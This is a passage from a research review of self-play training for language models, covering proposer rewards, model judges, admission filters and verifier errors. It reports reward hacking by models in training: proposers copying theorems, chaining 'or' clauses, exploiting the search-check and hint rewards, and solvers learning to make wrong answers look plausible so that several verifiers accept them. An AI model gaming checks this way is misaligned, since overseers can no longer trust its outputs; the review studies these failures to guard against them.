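Current proposers seem to learn little from the solve rate. Wei and colleagues replaced their solve-rate reward with a simpler one that gave 1 for a bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other, whatever its difficulty, and the results were almost as good. They attribute this to the solve rate being a single noisy number, which gives the proposer little information about which features of a bug made it hard. Self-play as a whole still raised scores by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two tests of software repair.

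*CompassPlay* reports a similar result for Absolute Zero's own formula. With no reward for the proposer, a 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 55.0% on coding tests and 48.0% on mathematics. With the difficulty reward, the averages were 56.9% and 47.7%. The figures without the reward come from a single run, so even the coding gain is uncertain.

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, found a much larger benefit from training the proposer. They trained a model to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, such as the name of a castle, searches for facts about it, and writes a question with that answer. Training both roles raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 41.5 to 49.5, while training only the solver raised it to 44.2.

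These results may not conflict. In Lu and colleagues' solver-only run, the proposer stayed fixed, and the solver soon answered about 90% of the proposer's questions correctly. In the other two systems, both roles share one set of weights, so the proposer changes whenever the solver learns, even without a difficulty reward. The benefit may come mostly from having a proposer that changes at all.

### Narrow problems and a theory of variety

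A proposer can also keep the solve rate in the rewarded range with valid problems that exercise only one narrow skill. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the proposer adds digits as the solver improves, and the solver never becomes able to multiply numbers of arbitrary length. Joining several moderately hard problems into one has the same effect, because the solver must get all of them right.

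*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives a mathematical model in which all theorems are points in a network. Two theorems can be linked only if every possible solver of a given kind has nearly the same chance of proving each. The proposer moves at random from known theorems to linked ones, and the solver trains on the theorems the proposer reaches.

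Their main result is that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds, under two assumptions. The first is that any finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, relative to the total number of links its members have. The second is that training works well enough on the theorems the proposer supplies. The proof does not address whether real theorems are this well connected.

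Even exponential growth would not rule out a narrow solver, since the new theorems could all be longer and longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a fixed number of links of any theorem the solver can prove. Suppose two solvers can each prove six theorems, but one solver's theorems all lie in the same cluster while the other's are split between two. The second solver has more new theorems within reach. Chen and Li also describe a proposer that chooses among neighbouring theorems to spread its problems as widely as possible.

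### Adding a quality score

Bailey and colleagues, at Stanford, tried a more direct remedy in a system called Self-Guided Self-Play. They start with a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems in Lean, from grade-school to undergraduate level, and try to prove as many as possible. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, play the roles:

- The solver attempts the targets and the generated theorems.
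- The proposer is given a target that the solver has not yet proved, and writes a simpler, related theorem.
- The Guide, the copy that stays fixed, scores each generated theorem for quality.

In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer's reward is a product:

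reward = difficulty × quality

The difficulty part is 1 − s. It drops to zero if no attempt succeeds or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in that round. For quality, the Guide rates how relevant the theorem is to the target (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether it has unnecessary conditions (0 or 1). The score is

quality = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

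with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 also makes the whole score zero. For example, a directly useful theorem (relevance 4) with a simple conclusion and no unnecessary conditions scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, which the system then rescales against the other rewards in the round. A theorem whose conclusion strings together several unrelated claims with "or" should earn nothing, however well its difficulty suits the solver.

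After practising on the targets for about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of them than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model proved with four attempts at each. That practice makes the result less surprising, and the comparison does not test either model on new theorems.

To compare methods over the long run, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved so far and estimated where it would level off. That ceiling was 67.1% for the full system, which they describe as "7% higher" than the ceiling for plain reinforcement learning on the targets. They don't specify whether this means percentage points, which would put the plain ceiling at about 60%, or a relative increase, which would put it at about 63%. The plain run had solved 59.5% of the targets after 4 million model outputs, which is compatible with either.

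Without the Guide, the share of the proposer's theorems whose conclusions were "or" statements rose above 80%, compared with under 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times as long as the targets'. For one geometry target, the full system produced a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a useful step towards the proof, while the version without the Guide produced a convoluted set of alternatives. The version without the Guide also supplied many more theorems that the solver could train on, so the number of usable problems is a poor measure of how much a proposer helps the solver learn.

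However, removing the Guide lowered the fitted ceiling only from 67.1% to 65.5%. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling typically varied by 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point drop is not much larger than the uncertainty. The full system did stay ahead throughout training. Most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning remained without the Guide, but it disappeared when they also stopped showing the proposer unsolved targets. Giving the proposer specific targets apparently mattered more than scoring the quality of its work.

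A fixed proposer did better than plain reinforcement learning but worse than a trained proposer, even one trained without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed proposer wrote, so fewer and fewer of them were useful.

The full system also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison somewhat favors the full system, since it uses only targets that one particular run failed to solve and allows the full system about twice as many outputs. In the rounds leading up to a target's first proof, more of the theorems written for that target were suitable for training, which fits the idea that the generated theorems act as stepping stones. But a solver that is getting better at an area of mathematics would probably solve more targets and more generated theorems in that area, even if the generated theorems did not help.

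### Rewarding progress towards target problems

*CompassPlay* replaces the difficulty formula with an estimate of how much a generated problem would help. Two problems can both have a solve rate of one half while only one teaches something relevant. The most direct test would be to train a copy of the solver on each batch of problems and measure its improvement. The researchers reimplemented SOAR, an earlier system that does this, and found that it took 109 GPU-hours for 20 training steps, while their method took 95 GPU-hours for 200.

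The cheaper method uses gradients. A gradient shows how to change a model's weights to make it better or worse at producing a particular solution. *CompassPlay* computes one gradient for a verified solution to the generated problem and another for solutions to a set of target problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = cos(gradient for the generated problem, gradient for the targets)

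The reward is 1 if training on the generated problem would move the weights in exactly the direction that helps with the targets, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Only problems with a mixture of right and wrong attempts can receive it. For a small training step, the benefit to the targets also depends on the lengths of the gradients. The formula leaves these out because a problem with a very long gradient could otherwise score well even if its direction were no better. In principle, this reward should be low for guessing games, since learning a random number does not help with anything else.

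In the coding experiments, the targets were 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, the new reward raised the average from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding tests and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. Each figure averages three runs, and the mathematics results varied by almost 3 points between runs, so the mathematics gain could be partly luck. Computing the gradients makes each step about a third slower. After 69 GPU-hours of training with each reward, the new reward led by about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

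On the same 3,323 Lean theorems that Bailey and colleagues used, the proposer ended up mostly copying theorems. This time it saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward compared the new theorem's gradient with the gradient for that proof, so the easiest way to match the gradient was to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. In an earlier round that the researchers examined closely, 77.5% were exact copies apart from the names of theorems and variables.

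Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor kept near-copies below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. The factor falls to zero as the wording of the two theorems becomes identical. With this change, the system matched the difficulty reward's 150-round result using 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 rounds, it had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, a small difference given that each was run only once.

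### Penalties for invalid problems

Developers also have to decide what reward a proposer should get for a question that is malformed or fails a check. In *Search Self-play*, this reward is normally zero. When Lu and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.1 instead, the share of valid questions fell almost to zero.

The cause is the proposer's training method. The proposer writes one question per prompt, and training makes that question more or less likely in proportion to its reward. A reward of zero changes nothing. A negative reward makes the invalid question less likely but provides no information about what a valid one looks like. The proposer's output became more random and therefore even less likely to be valid, so the penalties continued. In a run with the normal reward, the share of valid questions started near zero and rose to about half, which suggests that with a penalty, almost every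 early update would be negative.

Meanwhile, the solver's reward went up. Few new questions were coming in, so the solver was practising on stored ones and memorising their answers. A developer who tracked only the solver's reward would have missed the failure.

Much larger penalties can be harmless in other systems. Wei and colleagues deduct a full point for an invalid bug, and *G-Zero* gives a badly formatted proposal a reward of −1, yet both systems improved. *G-Zero* compares each proposal with others in a group, so penalizing the bad ones also makes the good ones score higher by comparison.

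### Gaming the quality score

A proposer can learn to exploit a quality score that comes from a model. *G-Zero* raises this objection to model judges in general, because a model in training can learn to produce the formats or longer answers that a judge favors. The Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play also depends on human repairs. After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the generated theorems and changed the Guide's instructions to penalize them. The instructions therefore cover the tricks that this proposer found in that trial, and a stronger proposer might find others.

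The proposer showed no obvious sign of gaming the Guide in the main run. Its quality scores stayed high throughout, and its theorems kept roughly the length and form of the targets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Guide's instructions directly penalize long "or" statements. The number of targets proved is a better test, because Lean checks every proof without using the Guide.

The product in the reward also gives some protection against a proposer that copies the target with new variable names to score highly for relevance. The Guide has instructions to give such copies a relevance of zero. If it misses one, the solver will probably fail on the copy, because it has never proved the target. The difficulty part would then be zero, and so would the whole reward. The proposer in *CompassPlay* did not face this obstacle, because it was copying theorems that the solver could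 already prove.

In *Search Self-play*, a question enters training only if a model can answer it from the pages that the proposer found. Lu and colleagues describe how the proposer can game this check. If it has found five biographies, it can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" This question is easy to answer with those five pages but impossible without them, so it passes the check and the solver then fails. The proposer earns 1 − s even when s = 0, so such a question earns the maximum reward. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues mixed unrelated pages into the check. Adding four pages raised the average score on questions that require several facts from 38.2 to 41.6, but adding seven lowered it to 35.9, probably because the extra pages confused the checking model.

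Proposers can also exploit rewards that don't rely on judges. The proposer in *G-Zero* writes a question and a hint, and gets a higher reward when the hint makes the solver's original answer less likely. The researchers had to penalize long hints and repeated questions to stop the proposer from using them to increase its reward. A misleading hint could also make the original answer less likely, and the formula does not distinguish it from a helpful one.

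Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of stepping stone that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour generated theorems that the solver proved shortly before it proved the target. This would tie the quality score to results that Lean has checked, although the solver can prove a theorem just before the target without that theorem having helped.

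## Deciding which generated problems to admit

Changing the proposer's reward affects the problems it writes later, but flawed problems it has already written can still end up in training. Most systems therefore use an admission filter to decide which generated problems enter the training set. The filter may be a few automatic checks, a model that reads each problem, or several models that try to solve it.

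### From draft to training problem

*Agentic Proposing* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusually thorough version. Its main proposer, a 4-billion-parameter model, works from a library of "skills", short instructions for building a certain kind of problem. A much larger model extracted the skills from existing texts and problems. The proposer learns first by imitating a teacher model's sessions and then by reinforcement learning.

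In each session, the proposer drafts a problem that combines several skills, looks for contradictions, runs code to test parts of the problem, revises it, and submits it. It can also drop a skill that doesn't fit, which it did in 14.5% of sessions. With this option, 82.3% of the problems passed the later checks, compared with 68.7% without it.

One recorded session shows both the value and the limits of this routine. The draft described a function that starts at zero and whose slope is never larger in absolute value than the function itself, and it assumed that the differences between the function's values at successive whole numbers approach a positive number c. The proposer worked out that such a function must be zero everywhere, which makes c zero, and changed the task to proving that c = 0. This removed the contradiction, but the final problem also requires the solver to verify an unrelated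 fact about polynomials, and the proposer's code tested only that fact.

Three models from different developers then check the submitted problem: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Each one sees the problem and the full record of the proposer's session, solves the problem, votes on whether it is valid, and explains its vote. The system picks one of the three at random to carry out a second audit. A problem passes only if

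- at least two of the three models vote that it is valid,
- their explanations give a complete solution and mention no ambiguity or missing information, and
- their final answers all match, or the auditor confirms the correct answer and explains the discrepancy.

Suppose one of the three models misreads "at most" in the list problem and answers 1 while the other two answer 3. The problem can still pass, but only if the auditor confirms 3, and there is a one in three chance that the auditor is the model that misread it.

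A separate set of models measures difficulty. They see only the finished problem and make 16 attempts at it. The system starts with a small model and switches to a stronger one when the current model's average accuracy drops below 30%. The proposer's reward for the finished problem is

reward = V × (B + D)

The proposer earns its main reward only for problems that pass the verifiers' checks. This reward is a fixed base plus a difficulty bonus of λ(1 − s), where s is the solve rate and λ sets how much difficulty counts. The bonus is 0 if all 16 attempts fail. If the base and λ were both 1, a valid problem solved in 4 of 16 attempts would earn 1.75, and a valid problem that no attempt solved would earn 1. A problem that forces the solver to guess therefore earns this reward only if the verifiers fail to reject it. The proposer also earns smaller rewards for code that runs and for coherent reflection.

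Jiao and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics and coding problems made this way to train a solver with 30 billion parameters. Its accuracy on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition with 30 questions, rose from 85.0% to 91.6%, averaged over 64 attempts per question. Training on the same amount of data from PromptCoT 2.0, an earlier method for generating problems, raised it to 89.8%, a difference of about half a question. Across five mathematics and coding tests, the solver averaged 81.5% with Jiao and colleagues' problems and 80.8% with those from PromptCoT 2.0. According to the conference page for *Agentic Proposing*, the 4-billion-parameter proposer generated Jiao and colleagues' problems, but the paper's results table lists a 30-billion-parameter one.

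### How much the checking contributed

Most of the comparisons in Jiao and colleagues' paper concern the checking that the proposer does while it writes problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter solver on 10,000 problems from different versions of the proposer. The paper labels the solver's scores as AIME averages, but they match the average over four competitions, on which the solver scored 34.2 before training.

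| How the proposer worked | Solver's score after training |
|---|---|
| Wrote each problem in one go | 31.5 |
| Could also run code | 33.8 |
| Could also reflect on the draft | 33.4 |
| Full loop of drafting, checking and revising | 38.3 |

Only the full loop produced problems that improved the solver. With either kind of check alone, the solver did slightly worse than with no training. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.2 as proposer, where the score was 32.8 with plain prompting and 36.4 with the skill library and the full loop. The full loop also involves more work on each problem, so these results can't separate the effect of checking from that of extra effort.

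None of the comparisons removes the three verifiers or the audit, so the value of the admission filter is unknown. Jiao and colleagues did compare the verifiers' decisions with expert judgements on 100 samples. Single models were right 89% to 91% of the time, and a majority vote was right 93% of the time. Showing the verifiers the proposer's session raised this to 95%, and the audit raised it to 98%.

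These accuracy figures combine two kinds of error: accepting invalid problems and rejecting valid ones. In another test, the committee accepted 93.4% of 1,000 problems from the trained proposer. If a similar share of the 100 samples were valid, a verifier that accepted everything would be about 93% accurate. The full committee made two errors, but if both were invalid problems that it accepted, it would have accepted two of the seven or so invalid problems, a false acceptance rate of about 29%.

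### Lighter filters

*SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the committee with a single critic. One model acts as proposer, planner, solver and critic, starting from about 500 human-written problems. The critic reads only the question and scores it from 1 to 10 for solvability, logic, clarity, appropriateness and conciseness. The system rescales the score to 0–1 and admits questions that reach 0.7, which requires an original score of at least 8. The answer key must also be in a usable form; for a coding problem, for example, the tests must run.

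The critic never sees the key and is not instructed to solve the problem. It can catch the version of the list problem that omits k, but a clearly worded list problem with the wrong key of 1 would pass. Such an error can even raise the proposer's reward, which for an admitted question is the average of the quality score, the format score and the difficulty, 1 − s. Suppose the question has a quality score of 9, which rescales to 0.89, and perfect format. With the right key and a solver that succeeds half the time, the reward is 0.80. If the key is wrong and the solver always answers 3, s falls to 0 and the reward rises to 0.96.

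Peng and colleagues leave out the difficulty term for questions below the threshold, so that the proposer gains nothing from questions that are hard only because they are flawed. But the reward is then the average of the two remaining scores, so a question that scores 7 and has perfect format earns 0.83 despite being excluded from the training set. This is slightly more than the sound question in the example above earns.

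*SAGE* rewards the critic only for putting its output in the right format, so nothing directly teaches it to judge better. Leaving out this training lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's average over nine tests from 42.0 to 40.4, the same as before any self-play, with most of the loss in coding. The critic still filtered questions in that run, so the paper does not test what happens without a filter.

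In a longer run, accuracy peaked at 69.5% after 100 to 140 steps and fell to 61.6% by step 240, while the pool of admitted questions grew from 1,136 to more than 20,000. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model became too specialized in its own problems. A growing share of wrong answer keys could produce the same decline, and the published measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

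Other systems use only automatic checks. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately for each of 28 hard programming problems, using related problems that the model wrote itself. The proposer writes a program first and then words the problem to fit it. The filter rejects programs that crash or take too long, and test sets that are too small, contain only duplicates, or have the same output for every test. Each rejection carries a penalty of 0.5 for the proposer. Rejections became less common during training, and the share of correct submissions to the 28 problems rose by 35 points. The filter does not check whether the wording matches the program.

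### The share of admitted problems that are valid

The quality of the admitted problems depends on the share of drafts that are valid. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid problems and 20% of invalid ones, and the proposer writes 1,000 drafts. If 400 drafts are valid, the verifier admits 360 of them and 120 of the 600 invalid ones, so 75% of the admitted problems are valid. If 100 drafts are valid, it admits 90 of them and 180 of the 900 invalid ones, so only 33% of the admitted problems are valid.

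In general, if b is the share of drafts that are valid,

valid share = (b × true acceptance rate) / (b × true acceptance rate + (1 − b) × false acceptance rate)

When only a tenth of the drafts are valid, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3.3% to bring the valid share of accepted problems back to 75%. Keeping the 20% rate but requiring a second, equally good verifier to accept each problem too would raise the valid share from 33% to 69% if the two verifiers made independent errors, though models often make the same errors.

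This becomes a problem as training moves to harder material. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, had a model write mathematics problems with answers and measured how often a solver reached those answers. They treated a problem as valid if a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the intended answer. Problems with lower solve rates were less likely to be valid by this test. Some disagreements may be Gemini's own mistakes, which are also more likely on hard problems. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) targets topics on which language models, including the one writing the problems, are weak. The researchers therefore filtered the problems in several stages, took answers from three stronger models, and had people check the results.

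The verifier may also get worse. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution in *FLAMES* that filtering generated problems may remove some legitimate ones, especially hard ones. If the true acceptance rate in the example above fell from 90% to 50% while only a tenth of the drafts were valid, the valid share of accepted problems would drop from 33% to 22%. The filter would also discard half of the valid hard problems, which the developer most wants.

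### When invalid problems do little harm

A less accurate training set can produce a better solver if it is larger. Seegmiller and colleagues generated 150,000 problems, sampled three solutions to each, and fine-tuned a model once on the results. Keeping only the 45,000 problems on which all three solutions agreed gave an average score of 69.7 on two mathematics tests. Keeping every problem, with its first solution, gave 73.0. When they cut all the training sets to 45,000 problems, the scores for the six filtering methods were within 0.7 points of each other. Strict filtering improved the data too little to make up for the loss of problems.

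Havrilla and colleagues likewise found that harder problems made better training data even though more of them were invalid. Reinforcement learning can also tolerate some noise. In one set of runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs. Raising its false acceptance rate from 5% to 50% lowered the solver's best score only from 0.892 to 0.878.

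In all of these experiments, the set of problems did not depend on how training went. In self-play, a bad problem can change the model that writes the next batch, so errors may build up.

### Self-play with and without a filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. Their Python task works like Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a program's output, and Qwen3-4B-Base was both proposer and solver. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any response that the system could parse entered the training pool.

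The researchers also varied the rewards for the solver and the proposer. The solver earned a reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other attempts. Under the agreement reward, an answer given in 12 of 16 attempts earned 12/16. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and the system judged failure against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table gives the final accuracy for the seven combinations, including accuracy on a second task in a much simpler programming language. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the second task.

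| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Proposer's reward based on | Python task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
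| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, every run with the filter improved and every run without it ended with accuracy below 0.01, whichever rewards it used. Pu and colleagues attribute the failure of solvers rewarded for the true output to programs that have no unique correct output. For example, some programs print a set of items in an order that changes between runs, so even a correct prediction may not match. This would explain why the solver stopped learning, but it does not fully explain why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero, because a reward unrelated to correctness does not consistently favor wrong answers.

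### How agreement settles on a wrong answer

Solvers trained with the agreement reward failed in a different way. Suppose five of eight attempts at the list problem answer 1, which is wrong, and three answer 3. Each attempt that answered 1 earns 5/8, and each that answered 3 earns 3/8. The average reward is about 0.53, so answering 1 earns more than average and training makes it more likely. Next time perhaps seven attempts will answer 1, and then all eight. Every attempt then earns the maximum reward, and training no longer pushes the solver toward a different answer.

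*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of this process for a single problem. In the model, training pushes the solver towards giving all n possible answers equally often. If the strength of this push is below 1/n, the solver almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong. A stronger push can keep the solver producing other answers, but it applies equally to all answers, so it cannot make the correct one the most common. In an experiment on competition mathematics, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

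A solver can also learn to give the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a 3-billion-parameter model, rewarded for matching the majority answer among its own attempts, came to answer 0 to different science questions. In one attempt, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but still gave 0 as the final answer. That attempt received the full reward because all the others had also answered 0.

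On the Python task without the filter, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy approached its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, meaning the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. With the filter on, agreement remained a good guide to accuracy when the proposer's reward used its own claimed outputs. This is surprising because the solver began at 14% accuracy. One possible reason is that when a program has a definite output, correct attempts all give the same answer while wrong ones give many different answers, so the correct answer can be the most common even if most attempts are wrong.

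That may not last indefinitely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement help at first if its confident answers tend to be right, but that all the methods tested eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. The runs by Pu and colleagues lasted at most 700 steps. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without answer keys works.

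### A better-informed proposer

Without the filter, the solver with the agreement reward collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used Python's true output instead of the proposer's own claim. Pu and colleagues argue that access to the true output leads the proposer to write cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree sooner. But they also say that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, which suggests that cleaner programs would delay it.

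Another explanation is that a proposer judged against the true output gets the most reward when the solver is wrong. This encourages it to write programs for which the solver's most common answer is wrong, and the agreement reward then reinforces that answer. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The effect may not be general. On the second task, the solver ended at 0.38 with the better-informed proposer and at 0.18 with the other, so the collapse was milder with the better-informed proposer. With the filter on, the better-informed proposer did no harm on either task.

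### Letting some bad problems through

Pu and colleagues also tested weaker filters that admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed the check, from 5% to 100%. They used the agreement reward with the proposer's claimed outputs. At 5%, the gap between the reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%.

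This collapse on the task the model was practising did not show up in a broader test that mixed several kinds of problem. When the filter admitted 40% of the failed programs, the average score on the broader test was 0.329, slightly above its starting level of 0.313. It fell below that level only when the filter admitted 70% or more.

These percentages are false acceptance rates, not the share of bad problems in the training pool. The filter still accepted every valid program. By the formula above, a 40% rate gives a pool that is 71% valid if half of the drafts are valid, but 22% valid if a tenth are. A proposer that writes more faulty programs would therefore probably need a stricter filter.

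In the theory of noisy checkers, a solver keeps learning as long as J (true minus false acceptance rate) is above zero. Pu and colleagues contrast this with their own result, in which accuracy collapsed when J was still 0.6, and conclude that self-play amplifies the noise. That is plausible, but the two thresholds are not directly comparable, because the theory's J measures errors in marking answers, while theirs measures errors in admitting problems, and their solver had no true answer key.

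Admitting a few bad programs also did not help when good ones became scarce. Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, mainly because few were still of suitable difficulty, and learning stalled. The researchers then tried a run that used the strict filter for 150 steps and a 5% false acceptance rate after that. Its accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that used the strict filter throughout. The run that used 5% from the start had done much better than the one that switched, which suggests that results near this false acceptance rate vary considerably from run to run.

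### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep self-play stable and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The Python results support this, but the second task fits it less well. Its programs use 15 simple operations on two whole numbers and always give a single whole number or an error, so their outputs are never ambiguous. On this task, whether a solver without the filter collapsed depended on the reward. Solvers rewarded for the true output ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting level of 0.53, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18.

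Pu and colleagues reply that the simple language replaces the filter because it rules out ambiguous programs from the start. The narrower claim is that a solver with a true answer key seems to need problems with definite answers, which can come from either a filter or the kind of task. But a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed without a filter even when every program that ran had a definite output.

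A solver can also avoid collapse without learning. The solvers with a true key did not clearly improve without the filter, whereas all three runs with it ended between 0.60 and 0.63. But each figure comes from only 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 means little.

The strict filter in these experiments only had to check whether code runs and repeats its output, which a program can test exactly. The model verifiers in *Agentic Proposing* and *SAGE* have to judge whether a problem stated in words makes sense, and they will let some invalid ones through. Training with them is therefore closer to the runs that admitted some bad programs, but nobody has measured how many invalid problems they admit during training.

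## Judging a shown answer or solving the problem first

Many filters and rewards depend on a model deciding whether a given answer is correct. The model can judge whether the answer looks right, or it can solve the problem itself and compare the two answers. Papers call both methods verification, but the methods fail in different ways.

Suppose a solver answers 1 to the list problem ("How many numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most 5?") and explains that only the 3 is small enough. A verifier that judges the shown answer may accept it because the explanation is short and tidy. A verifier that first counts the numbers that are at most 5 gets 3 and rejects the answer.

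A verifier that judges a shown answer risks anchoring, which means the answer shifts its judgement towards that answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman used the word for people's tendency to adjust their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one. Language models also show this tendency. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested them on questions written to provoke the effect and found that reasoning reduced it more than the other remedies but did not remove it.

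Model verifiers may also lean towards accepting answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer, although that share depends partly on how many answers were wrong.

### A solver trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained open Qwen3 models on their own judgements of shown answers. The questions came from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of human-written school arithmetic problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then acted as verifier, accepting or rejecting each answer after reading it and its explanation without an answer key. When the model had accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training made the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

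As a separate check, a program compared each final answer with the correct one from the dataset, but neither the solver nor the verifier saw the result, and training did not use it.

On the 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 72% of its own answers before training and 94% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The untrained model accepted 65% of its wrong answers, so much of the gap between acceptance and accuracy existed before training. Training widened the gap from 51 to 74 percentage points.

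These figures come from a solver that had little chance to reason in writing. Zhou switched off Qwen3-4B's thinking mode and told it to return only a short record with a final answer and a trace of its working. Zhou did this because the model gets most problems of this kind right when it can reason, which would have left few wrong answers to study.

A control run supports the view that the verdicts caused the inflation. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The solver had not simply learned to pad its answers, since the wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before. They were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

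### Other verifiers accept the same wrong answers

If the solver had only learned the quirks of one verifier, a different verifier should still catch its mistakes. Zhou gave the solver's answers to verifiers of other sizes and from other developers, none of which had been used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each verifier accepted in the run with the mildest effect.

| Verifier | Before the solver's training | After |
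|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the solver's own starting model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Requiring three model families to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone. The rule passed 65% of the wrong answers, averaged over all three runs. It would have passed about 47% if the three families had made independent errors.

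Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every verifier responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three verifiers accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each verifier then has a false acceptance rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time (0.5³). But they tend to accept the same plausible answers, so the figure is about 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. A solver that learns to make its wrong answers look plausible raises this figure towards 73%. No rule for combining the verdicts helps as long as an extra acceptance always counts in an answer's favour.

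Training the solver against all three families increased the share of its wrong answers that the three-family rule accepted, from 41% at the start of these runs to 73% at the end. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### How accuracy limits the gap

The gap follows from the solver's accuracy and the verifier's two acceptance rates. If a is the share of answers that are correct, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate, then

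acceptance = aT + (1 − a)F

Subtracting the accuracy a gives

gap = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T)

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. Before training, a was 0.209, T was 0.964 and F was 0.651, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.51. The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the verifier accepts everything.

This limit holds for any verifier because acceptance can never exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment shows how close training came to the limit. With accuracy at 0.20, the gap could not exceed 0.80, and it reached 0.74.

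When Zhou let the solver reason, accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model started at 89% accuracy, and the verifier accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

The gap can be small even when the verifier is unreliable. In one run with reasoning, the verifier still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but only about 16% of the answers were wrong. The gap could therefore become large again on problems that the solver usually gets wrong.

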